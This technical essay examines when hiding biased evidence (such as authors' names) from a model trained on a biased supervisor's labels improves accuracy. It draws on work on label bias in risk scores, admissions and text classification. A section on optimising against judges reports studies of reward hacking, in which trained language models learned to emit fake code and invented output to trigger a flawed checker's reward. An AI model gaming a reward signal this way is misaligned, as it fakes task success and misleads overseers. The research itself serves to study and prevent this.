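*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) presents the theory closest to withholding. Its example is images of cows, which mostly appear in pastures, and camels, which mostly appear in deserts. A supervisor that has seen few cows in deserts makes errors that depend on the background. In the paper's model, the student inherits less of this error when its background features overlap less with the supervisor's. With no overlap, the student is in the same position as if the background had been withheld from it.

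Even then, the student's gain depends on the mixture of examples. With enough labels, the student always improves on its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are as common in its training data as they were in the supervisor's. The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the two shares. With 40% unusual backgrounds in the supervisor's data and 10% in the student's, the student can end up worse than its supervisor, however many labels it gets. Errors that cancel over one mixture of cases may not cancel over another, which is also why the remaining bias depended on who wrote the reports.

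Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers on four datasets with such correlations, and the results matched their theory. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced the student's gain over the supervisor. The background in their theory has no bearing on the truth, so hiding it loses no relevant information, whereas hiding an author's record does.

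### A strong student may already resist some errors

A full-view student would copy all 0.04 of the evidence-driven error only if it copied everything. Real students often copy less, so the gain from withholding evidence should include only the errors that the full-view student would have had.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, though finding that point requires the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives the same pattern for a small neural network with a linear supervisor and plentiful data. The student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if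 trained too long.

How long a full-view student resists its supervisor's errors depends partly on the number of labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a linear student with too many labels from a fixed supervisor inherits the noise that the supervisor absorbed from its own training data. That noise is random in origin, but once the supervisor has absorbed it, the same input always gets the same wrong answer, so a student can learn it. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage even over a much smaller teacher. Large label sets therefore favour withholding evidence, because they make the restricted student's averages more stable and weaken the full-view student's resistance.

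Reinforcement learning offers another kind of protection. The student produces several answers to a question, and training reinforces those that match the label. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong label does active harm only if the student sometimes gives that wrong answer. Otherwise all its attempts score the same and it learns nothing from the question. Such labels still lower performance. A model they trained on 800 mathematics problems averaged 44.5% on six tests when a tenth of the labels were wrong in this way, and 36.1% when half were.

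*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to speech recognition, where a student rarely makes exactly the same error as its teacher. This doesn't help much with the reviewers' marks, because a report is either correct or incorrect. A student that is at all unsure will often give the wrong answer, and training will reinforce it.

To see how much the resistance matters, suppose both students copy the same share of the systematic error visible to them and otherwise answer as well as their view allows. The table shows how far each student's squared error exceeds the lowest that any full-view student could reach.

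| Share of the error copied | Full-view student | Restricted student | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0425 | 0.0050 | 0.0375 |
| Half | 0.0106 | 0.0031 | 0.0075 |
| A quarter | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |

When the full-view student copies half of the error, the gain from hiding the name falls to a fifth of what it was, because squared error falls with the square of the share copied. When the student copies a quarter, the evidence-driven error it still copies equals the information loss of 0.0025, and the institute gains nothing by hiding the name. The reviewers in this example are badly prejudiced, since their marks move five times as far with the author's standing as the truth does. With milder reviewers, the gain would vanish at a larger copied share.

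To measure the effect of withholding the name, researchers therefore have to train both a full-view student and a restricted student on the same marks and compare the two. If they compared the restricted student with its supervisor instead, they would attribute to withholding some improvements that a strong student might have made even if it had seen the name.

### When the text gives the author away

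Errors tied to X remain after W is withheld, and some errors that seem to be about W are partly tied to X. Suppose half of the reports in the example have a polished style and half a rough one, and well-known authors wrote 80% of the polished reports and 20% of the rough ones. Assume that, for a given author, style is unrelated to whether the report is correct, and that the reviewers ignore style.

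The restricted student learns that polished reports pass 80% of the time and rough ones 50%, but the true shares are 63% and 57%. Although it never saw a name, it favours polish by 30 points when only 6 are justified, the same five-to-one ratio as for names.

The evidence-driven error among reports of the same style falls from 0.04 to 0.0256, and the remaining bias rises from 0.0025 to 0.0169. So a style that identifies the kind of author four times in five returns 36% of the error that the institute meant to remove. This share is the square of the correlation between style and standing, here 0.6. The information loss also shrinks by 36%, from 0.0025 to 0.0016, because the student regains some of the genuine information in an author's record.

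If the style always revealed the author's standing, the student would learn 90% for one style and 40% for the other. It would then mark reports exactly as the reviewers did, even with the names removed from the file.

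## How can the loss and the gain be compared?

If a report's text gives no hint of the author, hiding the name removes all of the evidence-driven error but causes the full information loss. Under squared error, both are in the same unit, so the institute can subtract one from the other. A single number then determines whether a student that copies its labels perfectly does better with or without the name.

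### The break-even slope

For a given text and kind of author, let f = E[S ∣ X, W] be the reviewers' average mark, and let g = E[S ∣ X] be their average mark for the same text over all authors. The full-view student learns f and the restricted student learns g, so f − g is how far the marks move with the author. The truth also moves with the author, by

t = E[Y ∣ X, W] − E[Y ∣ X],

and the marks move further than the truth by

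d = (f − g) − t.

If d is zero, the reviewers give the name exactly the weight it deserves. Otherwise, d is the evidence-driven error.

The best possible answer for the report is E[Y ∣ X, W]. The full-view student misses it by the remaining bias plus d, and the restricted student misses it by the remaining bias minus t. Squaring these misses produces cross terms, but they average to zero, because d and t each average to zero over the authors of look-alike reports while the remaining bias is the same for all of those reports. That leaves

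full-view student's excess error = E[(remaining bias)²] + E[d²],

restricted student's excess error = E[(remaining bias)²] + E[t²].

Excess error here is the squared error above the lowest that any student with both X and W could reach, and E[t²] is the information loss. Since the remaining bias appears in both lines, withholding helps exactly when E[d²] is larger than E[t²]. Writing d out in full turns the difference into

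E[d²] − E[t²] = E[(f − g)²] × (1 − 2 × slope), where slope = E[(f − g)t] / E[(f − g)²].

This is the slope from a regression of the truth on f − g among reports that read alike. It measures how many points the truth moves, on average, for each point the reviewers' marks move. Withholding the evidence helps if the slope is below one half and hurts if it is above.

For a single kind of author, the rule comes from comparing three points on a line. The restricted student stays at the starting point, the full-view student moves to the reviewers' position, and the truth lies between them or beyond. If the truth is less than half as far from the starting point as the reviewers' position is, the restricted student is closer to it.

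In the running example, the reviewers' marks move 25 points in either direction and the truth moves 5, so t is ±0.05, d is ±0.20 and the slope is 0.2. With the remaining bias of 0.05, the formulas give the same excess errors found earlier for perfect copiers, 0.0425 with the name and 0.005 without it. The table uses the same reviewers, who pass 90% of well-known authors' reports and 40% of unknown authors' reports, and varies only how often each kind of author is right.

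| Share correct, well-known and unknown | Slope | E[d²], full-view student | E[t²], restricted student | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 65% | −0.2 | 0.0900 | 0.0025 | 0.0875 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 65% and 55% | 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0375 |
| 72.5% and 47.5% | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| 85% and 35% | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |

The information loss alone can overstate the harm of withholding. Suppose the institute deletes a whole cover sheet, which gives the author's name and also whether a second laboratory got the same result. The second laboratory's finding moves the truth by 30 points either way, but the reviewers never read that line. The information loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.0925. The full-view student's error also rises by 0.09, because the student learns from marks that don't reflect the finding, so the net gain from withholding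 is still 0.0375. Only the part of the truth that varies with the reviewers' marks matters for the comparison, because the full-view student would never have learned the rest.

The slope is also an average over all texts, weighted by the square of how far the marks move, so the name can still help on some kinds of report when the overall slope is below one half.

### A theorem about label bias

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, reached the same comparison from a different direction. They study risk scores, such as estimates of whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers of these scores usually lack the outcome they care about and train on a proxy, such as arrest. A common view holds that a model should get every available feature, since a useless one does no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that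 this can fail when the proxy is biased. With S as the proxy and W as the extra feature, their theorem is

full-view error − restricted error = E[Var(S ∣ X)] − E[Var(S ∣ X, W)] − 2 E[Cov(f, Y ∣ X)].

The first two terms measure how much learning the author improves prediction of the marks. In the running example they are 0.2275 and 0.165, and their difference, E[(f − g)²], is 0.0625. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, so the net gain is 0.0625 − 2 × 0.0125 = 0.0375, the same as before. The half-slope rule therefore follows exactly from their theorem and holds for any truth and any label with finite variance.

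The rule that they recommend is more cautious. The difference between the first two terms is never negative, so withholding must help if the covariance is zero or negative. For a single feature that enters the full-view prediction linearly, this becomes a rule about signs. The developer should leave the feature out if, among inputs with the same X, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the truth in the other, or doesn't correlate with the truth at all. (The 2023 preprint of the paper states only a version of this condition, without the exact formula.)

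Withholding helps whenever the two correlations have opposite signs, but it can also help when they have the same sign. In the running example, well-known authors are right more often and also pass more often, so both correlations are positive and the sign rule doesn't apply. Hiding the name still cuts the excess error by almost nine tenths. The rule covers slopes of zero or below, but withholding also helps when the slope is between zero and one half. The rule is easier to use, because a developer who doesn't know the truth may be able to argue for the sign of a correlation on general grounds but would need more than that to estimate the slope.

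Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use a simulation of arrests as an illustration. Each person has a level of offending in each of two periods and lives in a neighbourhood that the police patrol more or less heavily. Heavier policing makes arrest more likely. One model predicts second-period arrests from first-period arrests alone, and another also uses the neighbourhood. They then compare how well the two models predict second-period offending.

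Suppose that the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, and that two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area. Fewer offences lead to the same record there, so that person has probably offended less than the other and will probably offend less in future, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Living in the area therefore predicts more arrests but less offending, and a model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will move its estimate of offending the wrong way. The institute could mislead a model in a similar way if the report's text mentions how often others have cited it and the institute's fame inflates that count. Among reports with equal citations, fame might then be a reason for more doubt about the finding.

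The two rules can be compared using the formulas in the paper's supplement. All variables have variance 1, and the simulation sets three links to 0.4: from neighbourhood to arrest, from offending to arrest, and between a person's offending in the two periods. The fourth link, from neighbourhood to offending, varies. When it is zero, the slope is about −0.21. The signs are opposite only while this link is below about 0.09, but the slope stays below one half until the link reaches about 0.38. At a link of 0.2, the sign rule does not apply, but the slope is 0.23 and leaving out the neighbourhood lowers the squared error by about 0.08.

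Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, checked the theorem on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth and made biased labels by shifting men's scores up and women's down by a random amount. Their restricted model used only 396 measures that admissions staff consider relevant, such as grades and strength of recommendation. Their full-view model also used a numerical summary of the application's text, from which one can infer gender almost perfectly. The full-view model predicted the biased scores better, but the restricted model predicted the original scores better, and the gap in squared error closely matched the theorem's prediction. This case favoured withholding because the 396 measures capture nearly everything the officers' scores depend on, so the restricted model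 lost little information.

### When the labels contain only noise

Conversely, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the full view is always at least as good if the label is the truth plus noise unrelated to X and W. In that case f − g equals t, so the slope is 1 and d is zero. The full-view student has no evidence-driven error, so hiding the name only loses information.

Their noise is additive, but a mark of 0 or 1 can't be the truth plus an independent error, because a correct report can only be marked down. The conclusion still holds if the errors are random flips. Suppose the reviewers mark each report correctly four times in five, whoever wrote it. The errors pull every average toward one half, so the reviewers' average marks move only 0.6 times as far as the true averages, and the slope is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The full-view student gives the name too little weight, but this is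 still better than giving it none. The same holds when wrong passes and wrong failures occur at different rates, as long as the rates add up to less than one and do not depend on the report or its author.

The reviewers underuse the evidence if the slope is above 1 and overuse it if the slope is below 1. Moderate overuse, with a slope between one half and 1, is not enough reason to hide any evidence.

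### The same comparison under log loss

Under log loss, the full-view student's excess error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the reviewers' marking rates, with the author known. The restricted student pays for the information it lacks, I(Y; W ∣ X), and also for the divergence between the average truth and the average mark. Withholding helps when

The loss and the gain can be compared by measuring both as expected KL divergence. Let Y be the true label, S the supervisor's label, X the evidence the student sees, and W the evidence withheld. If the student learns to match the distribution of the supervisor's labels given the evidence it sees, withholding W brings its predictions closer to the truth when E[ KL( Y ∣ X, W ‖ S ∣ X, W ) ] > I(Y; W ∣ X) + E[ KL( Y ∣ X ‖ S ∣ X ) ]. The left side is the student's error when it sees W. On the right, the first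 term is the information lost by withholding W, and the second is the supervisor bias that remains.

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.0075 bits of lost information plus 0.0078 bits of remaining bias, or about 0.015 bits. The left-hand side is about 0.197 bits, so withholding cuts the excess error by a factor of about 13, compared with 8.5 under squared error. Most of the full-view student's loss comes from well-known authors, where the divergence is 0.327 bits, against 0.066 for unknown ones. The student gives well-known authors only a 10% chance of being wrong, but they are wrong 35% of the time, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

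Squared error and this divergence are both Bregman divergences, which are each defined by a convex function. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) uses this fact to extend results about weak-to-strong training from squared error to log loss. The restricted student's error splits into information loss and remaining bias for every Bregman divergence. The full-view student's error has no such simple split, and the break-even point is generally not one half.

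For well-known authors in the running example, the restricted student answers 65% and the full-view student 90%. Squared error favours the full-view student on these reports if more than 77.5% of them, the midpoint, are correct. Under log loss the threshold is 79.4%. If the reviewers passed 99% of these reports, the full-view student would answer 99%. With the restricted student still at 65%, the midpoint would be 82% and the log-loss threshold 89.4%, so the share of correct reports would have to be more than 72% of the way from 65% to 99%. The half-slope rule therefore favours the full view too much when the supervisor is nearly certain and the institute cares about log loss.

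### Students that copy only part of the error

So far we have assumed that the full-view student copies the reviewers exactly. If both students instead copy only a share s of the error they can see, and otherwise weigh their evidence correctly, the institute should compare s²E[d²] with E[t²]. This is why the gain in the running example vanished for a student that copies a quarter of the error, since 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

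If the truth moves in proportion to the marks, the break-even slope is s/(1 + s), where s is the share of the error that the student copies. The slope is one half if the student copies all of the error, one third if it copies half, 0.2 if it copies a quarter, and about 0.09 if it copies a tenth. A developer who believes the student copies little of the error should therefore withhold evidence only if it has almost no bearing on the truth.

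This assumption favors the full-view student, because it supposes that the student has already learned how much the name should count. A student may instead respond less to the name than the reviewers do, copying the same share s of the justified and the unjustified movement. Its answer is then g + s(f − g), and withholding helps if the slope is below s/2. In the running example, the break-even share is 0.4 instead of 0.25. A student with s = 0.2 would happen to give the name exactly the right weight.

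The linear theories support the second picture more than the first. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, more labels can shrink a linear student's own fitting error toward zero, but they don't remove the error it inherits along the directions it has learned. If the name lies along a learned direction, s is 1. Otherwise, the full-view student barely uses the name, so hiding it changes little.

The developer cannot determine s from the reviewers' errors alone. Li and Cai show that even when the correlations among several supervisors' errors are fully known, a range of student errors remains possible, because the range depends on what the student picks up from its supervisors in training. The developer has to train the student and measure how much its answers change when the name changes.

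### When the scoring rules disagree

Accuracy agrees with the other two measures in the running example. The restricted student calls every report correct and is right 60% of the time. The full-view student calls well-known authors' reports correct and the others incorrect. It is right on 65% of the first kind and 45% of the second, an average of 55%. The table adds three groups of reports in which the measures disagree. Well-known authors wrote half of each group, and each cell gives the full-view student's figure before the restricted student's.

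| Share correct, well-known and unknown | Share that reviewers pass | Accuracy | Excess squared error | Excess log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 55% | 90% and 40% | 55% against 60% | 0.0425 against 0.0050 | 0.197 against 0.015 |
| 55% and 45% | 90% and 10% | 55% against 50% | 0.1225 against 0.0025 | 0.586 against 0.007 |
| 70% and 52% | 70% and 48% | 59% against 61% | 0.0008 against 0.0085 | 0.002 against 0.026 |
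| 85% and 45% | 99% and 31% | 70% against 65% | 0.0196 against 0.0400 | 0.231 against 0.133 |

In the second row, the reviewers greatly exaggerate but in the right direction. An institute should therefore keep the name if it only wants a yes or no, and hide it if it uses the student's probabilities. In the third row, the reviewers are almost perfectly calibrated, but their one small error moves unknown authors' reports across the 50% line. The full view therefore gives much better probabilities but slightly worse verdicts. In the last row, the slope is 0.59 and squared error favours keeping the name, but log loss favours hiding it because a few near-certain answers turn out wrong.

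The right measure depends on how the student will be used. Accuracy suits an institute that acts on every report the student passes and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Log loss suits one that relies heavily on the student's most confident answers. Squared error lies between them and has the simplest rule, but in a borderline case the institute should redo the calculation using its own estimate of the harm each kind of mistake would do.

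Some institutes only need a ranking, for example to decide which reports to check first. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared rankings on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county using AUC, the probability that a model gives a random person who offended a higher score than a random person who didn't. Nobody records true offending, so they simulated it from age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Leaving the district out of the model improved the ranking when living there made offending less likely at a given age and record, and worsened it when living there made offending sufficiently more likely.

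When reports read alike, any name effect in the right direction improves the ranking, no matter how much reviewers exaggerate it, so the break-even slope is zero. Exaggeration does harm when the student compares reports that read differently, because it can rank a poor report by a famous author above a good one by an unknown author.

### When another system optimises against the student

All of these measures average over a fixed collection of reports, but developers increasingly use judging models to provide the reward when training another model. Suppose the institute trains a writing model to produce reports that its student judges correct. Training will favor whatever raises the student's score, so the student's average error on old reports may be a poor guide to the damage its errors cause.

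A developer who trains a model this way usually rewards high scores while penalising departures from the model's original behaviour. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that the best policy for this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward ÷ penalty strength). A modest overestimate can therefore make a flawed output far more common. Suppose the writing model puts either a well-known or an unknown name on each report, initially in equal numbers, and the penalty strength is 0.1. The full-view student's scores of 0.9 and 0.4 differ by 0.5, so well-known names become e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as unknown ones and appear on more than 99% of the reports. Scores of 0.65 and 0.55, from a perfect judge of the original collection, would raise their share to 73%. The restricted student scores both names equally, so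 the share would stay at half.

Once the writing model can attach any name to any report, the name also stops being evidence. Suppose its reports are still correct 60% of the time whatever name they carry. The full-view student gives nearly all of them 0.9 and is off by 30 points, a squared excess of 0.09, about twice what it was on the reviewers' collection. The restricted student's excess falls to 0.0025, because withholding the name no longer loses any information. A slope of 0.2, or even 0.8, in the original data doesn't protect the institute, because optimisation has reduced that slope to zero.

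Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested how much the pattern of a judge's errors matters. They trained language models on long decimal sums, which a program can check exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the program's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of sums that two models got right after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
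|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" made both models far worse than when they started. They learned to write what looked like code and invent its output. When the word was "Certainly", the models still did the sums properly but stopped improving, because they got the reward either way. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether outputs with the rewarded feature are better or worse than average by the true standard, which is close to the sign of the slope. They also found that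 a checker's initial error rate is a bad predictor of how good the trained models are. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained worse models.

Egashira and colleagues used an artificial task and chose the errors themselves, but evidence from more natural judges supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Performance stalled or collapsed when a model could learn to trigger the errors, while random errors mostly slowed learning. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicted the result of training. In one study, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than it started,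 and judges at 92% or more improved it, but in another study a far more accurate checker added only 0.8 points. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

Whether to withhold evidence depends mainly on whether the optimised system controls it. A judge that never sees the word "python" can't reward it, and a student that never sees the name can't reward fame. But the writing model can't fake the result from a second laboratory. Hiding that result would make the student easier to fool, because it would leave the student with only the text, which the writing model controls completely.

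Comparing excess errors also assumes that the remaining bias doesn't matter to the choice because both students share it, which is only partly true under optimisation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given question leaves the best policy unchanged. If the restricted student is five points too lenient toward all reports on a topic, a writing model gains nothing from it. But the remaining bias can also include a preference for long reports, which the writing model can exploit.

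Removing one bias may even make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. They call this bias substitution and prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish it from a successful fix, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases, and none had been reported with the evidence needed to rule out bias substitution.

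A length penalty changes the score but not the judge's input, so the result does not transfer directly to withholding. Still, an institute that hides authors' names and then trains a writing model against its student should expect the model to exploit length, style or confident wording instead of names. The institute can use the half-slope rule to determine which student judges existing reports better. To find out which student is better to train against, it would have to train a writing model against each and check the resulting reports for correctness and for drift in features that reviewers are known to like.

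## What happened when students were shown less?

To apply the half-slope rule, a developer has to know how the truth varies with the hidden evidence, and they can't learn this from the labels alone. Researchers can get around this by using data for which they know the truth or have a reasonable stand-in for it. They train two models on the same labels, hide the evidence from one, and check both against the truth. Two teams did this, for patients who might need extra care and for applicants to a master's programme. Other experiments, which hid keywords from a text classifier and software tests from models that write code, address the tradeoff between lost information and removed bias less directly.

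### Labels from a keyword rule

*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) studied document classifiers trained on labels generated from keywords rather than written by hand. Someone lists a few keywords for each category, and a rule labels each document by the keywords it contains. For example, a review that contains "happy" is labelled positive. If a document contains keywords for several categories, it gets the category whose keywords appear most often. This rule is the supervisor, and the keywords are the evidence behind its errors.

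In a collection of online discussion posts, for example, the rule labelled a complaint about pointless options on cars as a post about computers because it mentioned power windows. It labelled a post about arrests at an abortion protest as science because it mentioned a circuit judge. Across six collections, the rule mislabelled between 11% and 32% of the documents it matched.

Dong and colleagues first checked whether the number of errors was the problem. They randomly changed some of the true labels so that the error rate in each topic, and the rate at which one topic replaced another, matched the rule's. They then trained one classifier on these labels and another on the rule's labels, and looked at the labels in which each classifier was most confident. High confidence was a good sign that a label was right when the errors were random, but a poor one when they came from the rule, because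 the classifier had learned that "windows" means computers and was confident about the car post too. This comparison measures how well a classifier can spot wrong labels, not how accurately it sorts new documents. The result agrees with the experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which students averaged out random flips but kept their supervisor's own mistakes.

They next deleted from each document the keywords that had produced its label and trained a classifier on the remaining text. The rest of the car post mentions cruise control and a rear-view mirror, so once "windows" is deleted, little in the text suggests a post about computers. The classifier's low confidence in that label is a useful sign that the label may be wrong.

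Dong and colleagues used the deletion only to choose which labels to trust. They kept the half of the labels that the restricted classifier was most confident in and treated the other documents as unlabelled. They then trained a final classifier on the kept labels, had it label more documents, and trained it again on its most confident answers, for five rounds. This final classifier saw the full documents, so the experiment does not measure how much information a restricted student would lose in use.

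The table gives the percentage of documents that the final classifier sorted correctly, averaged over five runs. The paper reports micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each document has exactly one label. The middle three columns differ only in what the classifier that chose the labels could read.

| Collection | Labels the rule got wrong | Trained on all labels | Half, chosen from full text | Half, chosen with keywords deleted | Half, chosen with random words deleted | Trained on correct labels only |
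|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 16% | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 13% | 80.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 11% | 87.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 26% | 68.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 32% | 73.0 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 2 classes | 28% | 71.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 79.6 |

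In five of the six collections, hiding the keywords from the classifier that chose the labels improved the result, by between 2 and 36 points. The largest gain, on the New York Times collection with 26 topics, is partly due to the full-text classifier choosing labels so badly that the result was much worse than using every label. A fairer measure there is the gain over using every label, which was about 9 points. That closes only a little over a third of the gap to a classifier trained on correct labels alone.

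On the film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, deleting the keywords lowered accuracy by 1.8 points compared with choosing from the full text. Results varied by more than a point from run to run, so the drop may be chance. A real loss would not be surprising, though, because the typical review in this collection has only 26 words. A word like "happy" is evidence that a review is positive, and the remaining words may not supply that evidence.

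### How many words to delete

A developer who inherits the labels may not know which keywords produced them. For this case, Dong and colleagues deleted a random share of the words in every document, hoping to remove the keyword and leave enough other words to indicate the topic. Suppose a document contains k keywords and m other words that point to its true topic, and each word disappears with probability p. The chance that every keyword disappears while at least one useful word survives is

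pᵏ × (1 − pᵐ).

The first factor grows as more words go, because the keyword is more likely to be among them. The second shrinks, because the useful words go too. The table shows this chance for a single keyword and for the typical number of useful words in three of the collections. (Dong and colleagues counted every word as useful except punctuation and common words such as "the", which is generous.)

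| Share of words deleted | Rotten Tomatoes, 13 useful words | AG News, 27 useful words | New York Times, 462 useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 67% | 85% | 90% |
| 99% | 12% | 24% | 98% |

With one keyword, the chance is highest when p = (1/(m + 1))^(1/m), which is about 82% for the film reviews, 88% for AG News and 99% for the New York Times. At the New York Times rate, only about six of the 462 useful words survive. Measured accuracy also rose as Dong and colleagues deleted more words, peaked when they had deleted roughly nine tenths or more, and then fell. It peaked at a lower deletion rate for short documents, as the formula predicts.

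A student model can still identify the topic of a long document after losing almost all its words, because the words repeat one another's evidence. The formula relies heavily on this repetition, since it treats one surviving word as enough. It would work badly for documents where the correct answer depends on a particular sentence, as it might in a technical report with one faulty step.

Random deletion also beat the deletion of the known keywords in four of the six collections. Removing the keyword can't explain that, since both methods remove it. Dong and colleagues suggest that random deletion also makes the classifier less likely to memorise its training documents. To separate the two effects, they repeated random deletion on both versions of 20 Newsgroups but always left the keywords in place. This deleted only one or two fewer words per document, but the results were significantly worse.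 Deleting all the keywords first and then random words was only slightly better than random deletion alone. Hiding the keyword therefore accounts for an important part of the gain in the random-deletion column, but not all of it.

They also tried random deletion on labels from X-Class, a method that assigns topics by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. Random deletion produced no significant improvement. Their explanation is that no small set of words determines these labels. If a document as a whole resembles the wrong topic, most samples of its words probably do too, so the error is still predictable from whatever the classifier can see. In the terms used for the reviewers, nearly all of this error is remaining bias. An institute can hide an author's name from its student if reviewers respond to the name, but it can't do the same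 with a confident style that runs through the entire report.

### Patients chosen by predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to decide which patients with complex needs get the limited places in programmes that provide extra care. Developers often train these scores to predict how much a patient will cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that one widely used score put white patients ahead of equally sick Black patients, because Black patients had less access to care and so cost less.

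To test their theorem about label bias in a setting other than arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data released by Obermeyer's team. They trained two models to predict patients' future medical costs. The full-view model had 150 predictors, which covered current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The restricted model had only the 128 that described current health. They ranked the patients by each model's predictions, enrolled those at the top, and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

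The restricted model found more of these patients at every programme size, and also enrolled more Black patients. The paper plots these gaps but does not give figures for them. The theorem covers squared error, and this result extends the pattern to a decision a health system makes, since the programme takes whoever ranks highest.

Past spending is probably the best available predictor of future spending, so a model trained on cost will rely on it. Among patients with the same recorded health, though, higher past spending may mostly reflect better access to care. Age is different, because older people do have more chronic illness. Hiding age must have removed some true information, but the gain from hiding the rest was larger. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues hid all 22 predictors together, so their comparison can't show whether hiding only the spending data and keeping age would have worked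 better still.

To protect patients, Obermeyer's team released synthetic records that only approximate the statistical relationships in the real ones. The measure of need, a count of chronic diseases, is also imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. That flaw probably helps the full-view model, which tends to select patients with good access to care, so it gives little reason to doubt the result.

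### Admissions with an injected bias

Nobody knows exactly how biased a health-cost label is, but Isley and colleagues knew the bias in their admissions study because they added it themselves. The officers had scored each of the 1,112 applications from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues then shifted men's scores up and women's scores down by random amounts that averaged b points, with b anywhere from 0 to 2.5. When b was 2.5, a man's label was on average five points higher than an equally good woman's.

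The first models took as input embeddings of the applicants' résumés, essays, letters of recommendation and transcripts. Gender was not included as a separate feature, but leaving it out hid almost no information about gender. A second model, trained to guess gender from the same embeddings, reached an AUC of 99.6%.

To measure how far the admissions model favoured men, they rewrote each application to look as if it came from a man and again as if it came from a woman, changing names, pronouns and similar signals. They then compared the model's scores for the two versions. Their theory predicts the average gap as

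gap in favour of men = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The 2b is the gap added to the labels, and 0.912 is how much the rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. At b = 2.5 the predicted gap is about 3.9 points, and the measured gaps matched the formula almost perfectly. If the programme admitted the top fifth of applicants by the model's scores at this level of bias, it would admit almost no women. The officers' own scores for the admitted class would also fall, because the model would rank weaker men above stronger women.

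*Redaction*, which means removing the signals of gender from the text before the model reads it, did not fully hide gender. Isley and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". They also neutralised titles, family roles, gendered occupations and memberships such as sororities. A model trained on embeddings of the redacted text could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.2%, where random guessing would give 50%. The embeddings evidently capture many slight differences between men's and women's applications that no list of gendered words covers.

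By a rough calculation, about 29% of the squared error due to the injected bias would return after redaction. This assumes that the guesser's scores for men and for women follow bell curves of equal width and that the two groups are about the same size. An AUC of 81.2% then means that the guesses account for about 29% of the variation in gender. By the rule from the reviewing example, in which style gave away an author's standing, the same share of the error would return. More applications might let a model guess gender better, which would raise this share.

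An audit can miss this error. Swapping names and pronouns will reveal no gap in the redacted model's results, because redaction turns both versions into the same text. The model can still favor applications that read like men's. An institute that deletes authors' names from its reports would learn just as little by checking whether its student's answers change with the name. A better test would be to train a model to predict the author's standing from the remaining text.

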